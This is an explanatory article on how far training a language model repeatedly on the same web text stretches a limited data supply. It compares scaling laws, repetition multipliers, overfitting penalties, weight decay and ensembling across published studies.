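# How far repeated training passes stretch the supply of web text

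## What does it mean to say that repetition stretches a stock of text?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting the program until it predicts each next piece of text well. Better models have generally needed more text, and the amount that people have written is finite. However, developers can train on the same text more than once. Training on it again usually improves the model, though less than the same amount of new text would, so a fixed stock of text can support more training than a single pass provides. Researchers have to measure how much more, and they use the result in forecasting when developers will have used all the public text on the web.

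### Tokens, loss and compute

Models read text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a forecast of the text supply from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that one token is about 0.8 of an English word, so a trillion tokens is roughly 800 billion words. At each position in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset. Epochs after the first are repetitions, so four epochs include three repetitions. The unique tokens are the tokens in the dataset counted once, however many times the model reads them.

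Researchers judge a trained model by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better. A loss of 2, in natural logarithms, corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven for the correct token. The most important measure is held-out loss, which researchers calculate on text they kept out of training. The distinction between training loss and held-out loss hardly matters in a single pass, because every token is still new to the model when the model predicts it. It matters from the second epoch on, because the model can overfit, memorizing its training text while its predictions on other text get worse.

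Training also costs compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. The six has a simple origin. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and working out the adjustments afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the model has met a token before. D counts repeats, and a repeated token costs exactly as much compute as a fresh one. Repetition saves text and nothing else.

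### The Chinchilla law and its assumption

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of its training data. Researchers fit one to many small, cheap training runs and use it to forecast a large run before paying for it. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. It takes its name from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that they then built to test it:

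L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because language is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a model too small to hold all the patterns in the text, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, which processed 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, giving a predicted loss of about 1.94. Doubling the text would cut the last term by about 18 per cent. Additional text therefore helps less and less even when every token is new, and any loss of value from repetition adds to that effect.

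The law has a single variable for data, the number of training tokens, and assumes that every token is new. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs of less than one epoch and left longer runs to future work. (The final Chinchilla model was trained on its Wikipedia text 3.4 times, but Wikipedia made up only 1 per cent of the mixture.) The formula predicts the same loss whether a model is trained on 4 trillion different tokens or on the same trillion four times. Two 2026 papers start from this gap, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* by Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues and *Practical Scaling Laws* by Bryant and Liu. Bryant and Liu describe current scaling laws as calibrated only for plentiful data and a single pass.

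### Effective data and the repetition multiplier

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) replaces D with effective data, the amount of fresh text that, used once, would give the same loss as the repeated dataset. The repetition multiplier is effective data divided by unique tokens. If 1 trillion tokens used four times give the same loss as 3.5 trillion fresh tokens, the multiplier is 3.5, even though the developer has paid to process 4 trillion tokens.

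Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, formally define the same ratio and call it the "effective reuse rate". They take the size of the smallest dataset that would match or beat the repeated run in a single pass, and divide it by the size of the dataset that the repeated run used. The definition requires each run to use its own best learning rate, the setting that controls how large the adjustments to the parameters are. Otherwise, a badly tuned single-pass run could make repetition look more effective than it is.

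The table uses the Chinchilla formula to calculate losses for the example, with a model of Chinchilla's size. The loss in the middle row is calculated by assuming that the multiplier is 3.5.

| Training run | Unique tokens | Tokens processed | Compute (operations) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^23 | 1.953 |
| Four epochs | 1 trillion | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.900 |
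| One pass, more text | 4 trillion | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.895 |

In practice, researchers first measure the loss of the repeated run, then look up how much fresh text gives the same loss in a single pass. A small error in the loss can cause a large error in the multiplier. Here, a difference of only 0.005 in loss separates a multiplier of 3.5 from one of 4. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) note that in their own experiments, where the single-pass curve is flat, an error of a few thousandths in the fitted loss substantially shifts the inferred effective data. They therefore estimate effective data from measured single-pass runs instead of a fitted formula.

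The result can also be expressed per token. In the example, the model processes 3 trillion repeated tokens, which have the same effect as 2.5 trillion fresh ones, so a repeated token is worth 0.83 of a fresh token on average over the three repetitions. If the value falls with each pass, a token in the last repetition is worth less than 0.83, and a multiplier means little without the number of epochs.

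### Two comparisons

The four-epoch run in the table is better than the run above it and worse than the run below it, so whether repetition helps or hurts depends on which run it is compared with. Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from comparing repeated training with different baselines.

One baseline is a single pass over the same data. The repeated run uses more compute, and the comparison shows whether the extra passes were worthwhile. This baseline suits a developer who has no more text and must decide whether to keep training. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixing the dataset at 200 million tokens of web text and placing no limit on compute. With ordinary training settings, their 300-million-parameter models improved with more epochs at first, then got worse as they overfit. Even before that point,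 the compute for an extra pass might be better spent elsewhere. In the example, three repetitions lower the loss by 0.053. Spending the same compute on a model four times as large, which reads the trillion tokens once, would lower it by about 0.03 according to the Chinchilla formula. Repetition is the better use of compute there, but it would not be if repeated tokens were worth much less.

The other baseline is a single pass over fresh data at equal compute. Both runs train a model of the same size on the same number of tokens, and the only difference is that one repeats text instead of using new text. The gap in loss, 0.005 in the example, is how much that repetition raises the loss. Chai and Xiong speak of the value of repetition when they compare with one pass over the same data, and of its cost when they compare with fresh data at equal compute.

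The multiplier compares a repeated run with both a single pass over the same text and an equally long run on new text. A multiplier of 1 means the repetitions added nothing to a single pass. In a four-epoch run, the multiplier is 4 if the repetitions were as good as new text. It can also drop below 1, when overfitting leaves the model worse than one pass would have.

### Why large models read their text once

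Repeated passes over the same text were common before large language models and in training the early ones. Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, listed 100 epochs for the first GPT, 40 for Google's BERT, and either 20 or 100 for GPT-2, whose developers had not reported the number. Komatsuzaki thought this wasteful. Training GPT-2 cost tens of thousands of dollars, while its 40 gigabytes of web text would have been easy to enlarge, so it made sense to collect more text and train on it once.

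In a small experiment, Komatsuzaki trained a 45-million-parameter model for 65,000 steps, either on 45 million tokens ten times over or on 450 million tokens once. The single-pass run needed only about 20,000 steps to match the best loss of the repeated runs, a speedup of 3.3 times. With an 18-million-parameter model, the speedup was 1.9 times. The single-pass runs showed no overfitting, and dropout, a standard remedy for it, only slowed them down. At equal compute, these results favor fresh data over repetition when fresh data are available, a condition Komatsuzaki states explicitly. They are much less informative for a developer who has run out of fresh data.

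Single-epoch training still became the norm, and other findings reinforced it. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) traces the caution about repetition in those years to studies that linked repeated tokens with memorisation and poorer performance on new text, and that encouraged developers to remove duplicates from their datasets. But *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) notes that the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM improved slightly with further training on repeated data, though less than it would have with fresh tokens.

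The most prominent exception was Galactica, a family of models for scientific text from Meta AI. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained the models for 450 billion tokens on a curated corpus of 106 billion, mostly from scientific papers, which amounts to about 4.25 epochs. Held-out loss kept falling through four epochs at every model size, from 125 million parameters to 120 billion. Only the largest model began to overfit, at the start of the fifth epoch, and they stopped training there. Scores on 57 mostly non-scientific tasks showed no sign of overfitting. Taylor and colleagues suspected that the quality of the corpus, or the nature of scientific text, let the model learn more from each token, but they did not test either explanation.

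Galactica was strong evidence against the view that repetition is harmful in itself, but it did not yield a multiplier for how far repetition stretches a stock of text. Muennighoff and colleagues observe that there was no comparison model trained for one epoch on an equal amount of unique data, so nobody could tell how far four epochs fell short of fresh text. Comparing the fourth epoch with the first in the same run is also imprecise. Developers lower the learning rate during a run, and much of the improvement comes as it falls. A model one epoch into a four-epoch run therefore has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ended there, so the loss curve somewhat overstates the benefit of the later epochs.

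Developers have since become more willing to repeat text, at least text they value highly. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Wikipedia text, mathematics, and Stack Exchange questions and answers were each repeated four times in the largest data mixture for a late stage of training OLMo 2, an openly documented model.

### Compute grows faster than text

Komatsuzaki's advice depended on text being easier to get than compute, but training datasets have been growing much faster than the supply of web text. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should divide additional compute about equally between larger models and more tokens, so five times the compute calls for about 2.2 times the tokens, the square root of five. Villalobos and colleagues estimated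 that the datasets behind notable language models grew at roughly that pace, 2.4-fold a year, between 2010 and 2024. They estimated that the text on web pages indexed by search engines grows by between 0 and 10 per cent a year, and Kim and colleagues use 3 per cent. At 2.4-fold a year, a training dataset doubles in under ten months, while at 3 per cent a year the indexed web takes about 23 years.

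## How much is a repeated token worth?

The usual estimate comes from a formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted in 2023 to the results of training runs that repeated data. It gives a repetition multiplier of about 3.7 at four epochs, rising towards a ceiling of about 16. The four-epoch figure has held up fairly well, but the ceiling has not. Other fits of the same formula put it anywhere between about 4 and 40. In several experiments, enough repetition made models worse, which the formula cannot represent.

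### The 2023 experiments

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 10 million and about 9 billion parameters, for up to 900 billion tokens and up to 1,500 epochs. They used C4, a cleaned collection of English web text, and made each smaller dataset part of the larger ones, so that a run on repeated data differed as little as possible in content from its counterpart on fresh data. They also matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, which avoids the distortion seen in Galactica's loss curve.

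One group of runs kept compute constant. Every 8.7-billion-parameter model in the group processed 178 billion tokens, but the number of unique tokens ranged from 178 billion (1 epoch) down to 4 billion (44 epochs). Four epochs on 44 billion tokens gave a held-out loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one epoch on 178 billion. At 44 epochs, the loss began to rise midway through training. Runs on OSCAR, a noisier web corpus, showed the same small differences for the first few epochs.

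Although the gap is just 0.5 per cent, a model of this size would need only about 148 billion fresh tokens to match the four-epoch run, according to a calculation from the single-pass formula in the 2023 paper. That is a multiplier of about 3.3, so each repeated token is worth roughly three-quarters of a fresh one.

The team also scored the models on 19 language tasks, on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and a perfect score is 100. The 8.7-billion-parameter models averaged 26.2 after one epoch, 26.8 after four, 22.4 after 14 and 18.3 after 44. These scores are noisy. The three-epoch model, for example, got 24.3, less than the models on either side of it. The 2.8-billion-parameter scores are more reliable because each averages five models. They were 20.9 after one epoch, 20.6 after four and 19.2 after 14. Four epochs did no detectable harm on these tasks, though the tests could easily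 have missed a small effect.

Muennighoff and colleagues also stretched their text by replacing up to half of the C4 data with Python code, and found no drop in the average task score of 4.2-billion-parameter models. They concluded that a developer could double a dataset by adding code, train on it for four epochs, and expect to do as well as with eight times as much unique data. The factor of eight multiplies two separate findings and counts four epochs as exactly four times the unique data, although their own formula gives 3.73. It also depends on using task scores. Models trained on more code had a higher loss on ordinary web text, so the factor of eight is not a repetition multiplier based on equal loss.

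### From a geometric series to a multiplier

The formula starts from a simple assumption: each time the model goes through the data again, the pass is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before. With U unique tokens and R repetitions, the effective data are

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

Everything after the first U is a geometric series, which sums to

D′ = U + U × ((1 − δ)/δ) × (1 − (1 − δ)^R)

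Muennighoff and colleagues write R* for (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is small, 1 − δ is close to e^(−δ), and δ is close to 1/R*, so (1 − δ)^R is close to e^(−R/R*). The formula becomes

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Dividing by U gives the repetition multiplier, 1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)). The best fit to 182 of the runs was R* = 15.4, so each repetition is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before. The figures in the table are calculated from this value.

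| Epochs | Multiplier | Average value of a repeated token | Value of a token in the last repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 44 | 15.4 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0 | 0 |

The full law treats model size in the same way. Unique text supports about one parameter for every 20 tokens, and parameters beyond that lose value with their own decay constant, 5.3. This affects how to read the table, because cutting the unique text also cuts the number of parameters that count at full value. Under the published constants, roughly three-quarters of the predicted extra loss for the 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs comes from surplus parameters, and only a quarter from repeated data. With both effects included, the law implies a multiplier of about 3.1 for that run, compared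 with the better-known 3.73, which includes only the data term.

### What R* means

The value of a further pass over the same data halves after about 11 repetitions. Muennighoff and colleagues describe R*, which is 15.4 repetitions, as roughly the "half-life" of repeated data, but by then a token in the next pass is worth only about 37 per cent of a fresh one. The repeated tokens up to that point are worth 63 per cent of fresh ones on average.

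In the formula, U unique tokens are never worth more than (1 + R*) × U fresh ones, however many times they are repeated. R* sets that ceiling, but it is not a recommended number of epochs or the point at which overfitting begins, since the loss in the formula keeps falling slightly with every pass. R* also describes only one way of training. The team held most settings constant and warned that the returns from extra epochs might depend heavily on the learning rate, the optimizer and dropout.

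Chai and Xiong measured something closer to a real half-life, the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average. It was about four to five epochs when they trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula gives about 25 epochs. Some of the difference probably comes from the training recipe, since Chai and Xiong used small models and no weight decay. Weight decay limits overfitting by pulling a model's weights towards zero. The gap is still too large to ignore when using the formula at ten or twenty epochs.

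### When more repetition makes the model worse

Loss rose in many of the 2023 runs. With 100 million unique tokens, adding parameters and epochs first cut the loss by more than half, then increased it. Some models went through double descent, in which loss rises and later falls again. Before fitting their formula, Muennighoff and colleagues removed as many of these runs as they could identify, because the formula allows repetition to become useless but never harmful. They also tried a version that allowed for harm, fitting it to 296 runs that included the damaged ones. It underestimated how quickly repetition loses value, and they dropped it.

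They defended removing these runs on practical grounds. A developer who sees held-out loss rising can stop training or choose a smaller model, so predicting exactly how far it would rise is of little use. They also expected better regularization (settings such as dropout that limit overfitting) to turn the rise into a plateau. This defence is reasonable for someone watching a single run, but it is less convincing when someone uses the fitted curve to forecast what many epochs would be worth, because the removed runs were the ones in which repetition worked worst.

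Later experiments suggest that the problem goes beyond a few outliers. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that loss eventually rose, both in fine-tuning and on general training text, whereas decay formulas predict that it levels off. Chai and Xiong could compare some of their repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and about a quarter of those runs ended with a higher loss than the single pass. In those worse runs, the multiplier was below 1, which the 2023 formula cannot produce for any R*.

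### An explicit penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues take a different approach. They count repeated tokens at full value and add the cost of overfitting as a separate term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, with every processed token counted as new. The last term is a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions, R, and with the number of parameters per unique token, N/U. The reasoning is that a large model overfits a small dataset more easily. In a single epoch, R is zero and the penalty disappears. P is the only new constant and has to be estimated from experiments.

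For those experiments, they trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, with 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and up to 16 epochs. They first fitted the Chinchilla constants to the single-epoch runs, then held them fixed so that only the repetition term could be adjusted to fit the multi-epoch runs. The fitted value of P was 0.023. On the 81 multi-epoch runs, the penalty law had an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit, compared with 0.58 for the exponential-decay formula. Both formulas have exactly one constant for repetition, so extra flexibility cannot explain the difference.

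The penalty also fits the 2023 runs better than exponential decay does, though Lovelace and colleagues had not used those runs in designing it. Refitted to runs of up to 64 epochs, it had a multi-epoch R² of 0.94, against 0.84 for exponential decay. The decay formula does much better here than on FineWeb and has some use as a summary. But Chai and Xiong found a similar contrast in a third set of runs, where the typical fitting error was 3 per cent for a law with a penalty for repetition and 13 per cent for one based on effective data.

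If the penalty law is right, no single value of R* can be right for models of different sizes. With 1 billion unique tokens, four epochs and the FineWeb constants, the law gives a multiplier of 3.7 for a 200-million-parameter model and 2.7 for a 1-billion-parameter one, while the decay formula for data gives both the same multiplier. A more flexible version of the penalty, with four constants, fits the FineWeb runs almost perfectly (R² of 0.99), and in it each further repetition does more damage than the last. As Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge, these results don't show that the same exponents hold for frontier models, which are far larger than any model in the experiments.

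### A borrowed baseline

The two laws also imply different uses of additional compute when text is limited. In the 2023 law, surplus parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens, so Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues recommend the opposite once compute is large relative to the data, and they attribute the difference to the baseline on which the 2023 law is built.

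A repetition law needs a single-pass loss curve as a baseline for repeated runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained models on C4 but had not published the constants of a loss formula for it. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore fitted a formula to 54 data points from those earlier runs, rather than to their own single-epoch runs, and checked that it reproduced the earlier estimate of the best model size. Both teams used C4, but they differed in details that shift the loss, such as how they split text into tokens.

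Lovelace and colleagues tested the borrowed formula on the 29 single-epoch runs in the 2023 data, which have no repetition, so a Chinchilla law should fit them well. Its R² was 0.71, and rose to 0.99 after they refitted its constants to those runs. The decay constant for surplus parameters then rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which effectively turns off that part of the law. That part had mostly been correcting for the poor baseline. Without it, the 2023 law also favors larger models and fewer epochs.

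They then used each law to choose a model size and number of epochs, and trained the resulting models. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, the 2023 law gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and the penalty law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model did better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller. The penalty law also led to the better model at two other combinations of data and compute.

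Muennighoff and colleagues also ran a direct test, which favored the smaller model. With 25 billion unique tokens, a 6.3-billion-parameter model trained for 9.7 epochs beat an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for seven. A poor baseline cannot explain this result, because the test compared measured losses. But the 2023 test had fifty times as much unique text as the newer one. It also used about 50 times the compute of a single pass over its unique text with a model sized at one parameter per 20 unique tokens, while the corresponding ratio for the newer test was about 270. Both results may be right within their own range. The refit removes the general argument for smaller models, but it does not show that larger ones are always better.

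### How much the choice of R* matters

The baseline has an equally large effect on R*. When Muennighoff and colleagues let data but not parameters lose value, their fit gave R* = 2.9. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same formula to much the same runs with a corrected baseline and got 23.8, or 38.7 with parameter decay included. On their own FineWeb runs, with standard weight decay, they got 7.8. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a value of about 32, twice the main 2023 estimate, from 100 ordinary next-token models trained on small subsets of C4 with the 2023 settings.

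These numbers imply similar multipliers for short runs, even though they appear to conflict. The table below is calculated from the published constants, using only the data term.

| Fit | R* | Multiplier at 4 epochs | Multiplier at 16 epochs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, data decay only | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, FineWeb | 7.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
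| Muennighoff and colleagues, main law | 15.4 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, 2023 runs, data decay only | 23.8 | 3.8 | 12.1 | 24.8 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 31.9 | 3.9 | 13.0 | 32.9 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, 2023 runs, with parameter decay | 38.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 39.7 |

R* varies thirteenfold and the ceiling tenfold, from about 4 to about 40, but the four-epoch multiplier only varies between 2.9 and 3.9. When R is small compared with R*, the multiplier is approximately 1 + R − R²/(2R*), so at four epochs (R = 3) it falls short of 4 by about 4.5/R*. Halving R* from 15 to 7.5 lowers the multiplier by roughly 0.3. The ceiling is 1 + R*, so any error in R* changes the ceiling by the same amount.

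The ceiling is also the part of the formula with the least evidence behind it, since it describes the very long runs in which loss often rises. The formula's curve cannot turn upward, so the R* of 7.8 is only the best fit it allows to a set of runs that included badly overfitted models. It does not mean that FineWeb text is worth 8.8 times its length after endless repetition.

The range from 2.9 to 3.9 does not cover all the uncertainty at four epochs either. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, repeated tokens could fall to half the value of fresh ones by the fourth epoch, which would make the multiplier 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5. That is probably too low for models trained with weight decay. For the 8.7-billion-parameter run of 2023, the estimate of 3.3 rises to about 3.5 with the constants that Lovelace and colleagues refitted to the 2023 data. That run is much larger than any in the later studies,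 and its multiplier depends on a measured gap in loss rather than an assumed value of R*.

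## What makes the multiplier larger or smaller?

A stock of text stretches further when it is large relative to the model, when the training settings limit overfitting, and when developers spread the repeats evenly over the text. These conditions hardly matter for a second epoch, which is worth nearly as much as fresh text in almost every experiment. By the eighth epoch, repeated tokens can be worth two-thirds as much as fresh ones or nothing, depending on these conditions.

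### Training tokens per parameter

Chai and Xiong made the most direct measurements, because they compared runs on repeated data with actual single-pass runs instead of a fitted formula. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for 1 to 16 epochs. The runs processed 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, counting repeats.

A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one, though estimates this close to 1 are imprecise. In a separate, longer run, a 59-million-parameter model was trained on the same 25 billion tokens twice, and a token in the second pass was worth 0.85 of a fresh one. A 0.2 per cent change in the measured loss could move that estimate as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.12.

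Later epochs differed more. At 5 tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token fell from about 0.9 in two-epoch runs to zero or below in eight-epoch runs. At 300 tokens per parameter, it fell only to about 0.65. Chai and Xiong summarize the pattern with a formula for the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

epochs at half value ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

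Here D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. The multiplier at that point counts the first pass in full and each repetition as half. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 5.5 epochs and a multiplier of 1 + 4.5 × 0.5, or about 3.3. A 1-billion-parameter model would process 20 billion tokens by reading 3.6 billion unique tokens 5.5 times, which would be worth about 12 billion fresh tokens. At 300 tokens per parameter, the same model would read 28 billion unique tokens 10.6 times, which would be worth about 164 billion fresh tokens.

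| Tokens per parameter | Epochs at half value | Multiplier | Multiplier in the 2023 law at the same number of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| 300 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 8.1 |

The formula slightly overestimates the multiplier at the low end, where the measured values of 4.0 to 5.3 epochs imply 2.5 to 3.2.

As the number of training tokens per parameter rises, the harm from repetition and the benefit of fresh text both shrink, but the harm shrinks faster. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss from repetition is almost proportional to the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. With 20 training tokens per parameter over four epochs, 5 are unique, and their fit gives an extra loss of about 0.012 bits per byte of text. With 300 training tokens per parameter over the same number of epochs, 75 are unique, and the extra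 loss is below 0.001.

Chai and Xiong acknowledge contrary evidence from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), who inferred from a fitted law in *Bridging compute- and data-optimal pretraining* that repeated tokens lose value as tokens per parameter increase. Chai and Xiong suspect the fitting method, because the upward trend in their own data disappeared when they used a fitted law instead of measured single-pass curves. However, Qin and colleagues also tuned weight decay for each run. Chai and Xiong used none, so their upward trend may not hold for well-regularized models.

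### Larger models on fixed and growing datasets

When the dataset stays the same, larger models reach their lowest loss after fewer epochs. Chai and Xiong trained eight model sizes on the same 1 billion tokens. Loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a 127-million-parameter model, 8 epochs at 252 million, 6 at 511 million, and 4 at both 1 billion and 2 billion. The multiplier was also smaller for larger models. In four-epoch runs, a repeated token had on average 0.81 times the value of a fresh one for a 59-million-parameter model and 0.59 times for a 1-billion-parameter model, which gives multipliers of 3.4 and 2.8.

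The best number of epochs barely changes with model size when the dataset grows in proportion to the model. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, it stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 on web text for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. If the text is fixed, doubling the model's size halves the unique tokens per parameter, which roughly doubles the harm from each extra epoch. If the text doubles too, the ratio stays the same. Lovelace and colleagues include the same ratio in their overfitting penalty.

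Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found the same shift when only part of the training text repeats. They repeated a fixed 100 million tokens of specialist text and mixed in general web text, which made up a fifth of each run. On mathematical and scientific text, a 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes beat 16 in all twelve paired runs, by about 0.5 in loss, while using half as many training tokens. The best number of passes for the small model would therefore have been a poor choice for the larger one.

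A developer who already trains on all the available web text has a fixed dataset. Each larger model would have fewer unique tokens per parameter than the last, so a developer relying on experience with smaller models would overestimate how many epochs the larger model could use.

### The theory of larger datasets

The multiplier can also depend on the size of the dataset. Yan and colleagues prove this for linear regression, a much simpler problem in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The model adjusts its weights after each example, much as a language model does, and the correct answers contain random noise. The main proof assumes that the inputs vary by at least a minimum amount in every direction and the learning rate is constant within each run.

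With n examples, a single pass leaves an error proportional to log(n)/n. Further passes reduce the error, but noise in the answers keeps it from falling below a level proportional to 1/n, so repetition can reduce it by at most a factor proportional to log(n). While the number of epochs is well below log(n), each epoch is worth almost as much as the same amount of fresh data. When it is well above log(n), the multiplier levels off at a constant times log(n).

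The ceiling grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, n. Going from a billion examples to a trillion raises the logarithm from 20.7 to 27.6, so the ceiling would rise by only a third. For data that follow Zipf's law, with a few very common features and many rare ones, Yan and colleagues find that the ceiling grows faster, as a power of n.

The logarithmic growth in the theory depends on assuming a constant learning rate. If the rate decays during training, as it usually does for language models, a single pass can come within a constant factor of the floor, and the multiplier then has a limit that doesn't keep rising with n. The theory therefore can't be used to predict how much further trillions of tokens of web text would stretch than billions. Yan and colleagues did find an effect in the predicted direction in language models. In their experiments with up to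 200 billion repeated tokens, the number of epochs at which the multiplier levelled off increased in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset size. The 2023 law doesn't include this effect.

### Weight decay

Developers can also tune weight decay, which is usually set to 0.1, a value inherited from single-pass training. Kim and colleagues, who trained on 200 million tokens, found that the best value was 0.8 for a 150-million-parameter model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for models with 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters. At 0.1, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, but with tuned weight decay, loss kept falling as models grew.

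Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the coefficient in their overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent, from 0.023 to 0.007. When they fitted the 2023 formula to the same runs, the higher weight decay raised R* from 7.8 to 14.0. That increases the multiplier from 3.5 to 3.7 at four epochs and from 7.6 to 10.2 at 16, so strong weight decay helps mainly when the data is repeated many times.

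Those figures somewhat overstate the benefit of strong weight decay. Strong weight decay raised the loss of single-epoch runs at every compute budget, and Lovelace and colleagues fitted each R* against single-epoch runs with the same weight decay. Repeated text was therefore compared with fresh text that the model had used less effectively. A developer with enough fresh text would choose weaker weight decay, and the multiplier would be lower against that baseline.

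Strong weight decay still produced better models when text was scarce and compute was plentiful. With 250 million unique tokens, strong weight decay and the usual setting performed about equally at 3 × 10^18 operations. At 10^19 operations, the best model with strong weight decay had a perplexity of 20.3, against 23.1 with the usual setting.

### Ensembles and the fivefold saving

Kim and colleagues also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. The models in such a group, called an ensemble, make partly different errors, which tend to cancel out. The researchers estimated that tuned weight decay and ensembles together could match their standard recipe with 5.17 times less data.

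That figure is a limit, extrapolated to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved a saving of 3.75 times. A single model of that size with tuned weight decay achieved 2.09 times.

Multiplying 5.17 by the 2023 multiplier of 3.7 for four epochs does not show that text stretches nineteenfold, because the two figures have different baselines. The baseline for 5.17 is a standard recipe that already repeats its data, using the number of epochs and model size that Kim and colleagues found worked best. That recipe would need about 1 billion unique tokens, which it would also repeat, to match the new recipe's limit on 200 million. The 2023 multiplier compares repeated text with fresh text for a model of a given size. Much of the 5.17 comes from larger models and from averaging their predictions, both of which can also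 lower loss on fresh text.

Another result from the same paper shows how much the multiplier can depend on the baseline. Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models beat one trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings, which they describe as a 17.5-fold data saving. On the 4 billion tokens, the average test score rose from 30.6 with the original settings to 40.6 with the ensemble. Repeating the data accounted for only 1.3 points of that gain, while smaller training batches added 3.9 points and ensembling added 4.8.

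Ensembles also need a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues' rule for choosing settings implies 16 epochs for each of the five 1.4-billion-parameter models. Training all five takes about 10,000 times as much compute as a single pass over the same text with a model sized at 20 tokens per parameter. Compute can be saved after training by replacing the ensemble with one model. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

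### How far the gains extend

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, tested whether gains like these continue as compute increases. They tuned many small runs and fitted formulas for the best settings. In the formula for weight decay, doubling the number of epochs raises the best value by about 58 per cent, and doubling the model size raises it by about 32 per cent. They then used the formulas to choose settings for runs with up to 12 times the compute.

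With 100 million unique tokens and fixed settings, loss fell to a minimum of 3.35 at 10^19 operations and then rose. With adjusted settings and ensembles, it was 3.27 at the same compute and below 3.20 at 10^20 operations. Adjusting the settings without ensembles did not prevent overfitting. Better weight decay postponed it, but the loss of single models still drifted above the prediction and eventually rose, though at a higher compute budget than with fixed settings.

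The gains at high compute also came less and less from repetition. In Baron and colleagues' recommended runs, model size and the number of epochs increased quickly at first and then nearly stopped increasing, while additional compute went into adding ensemble members.

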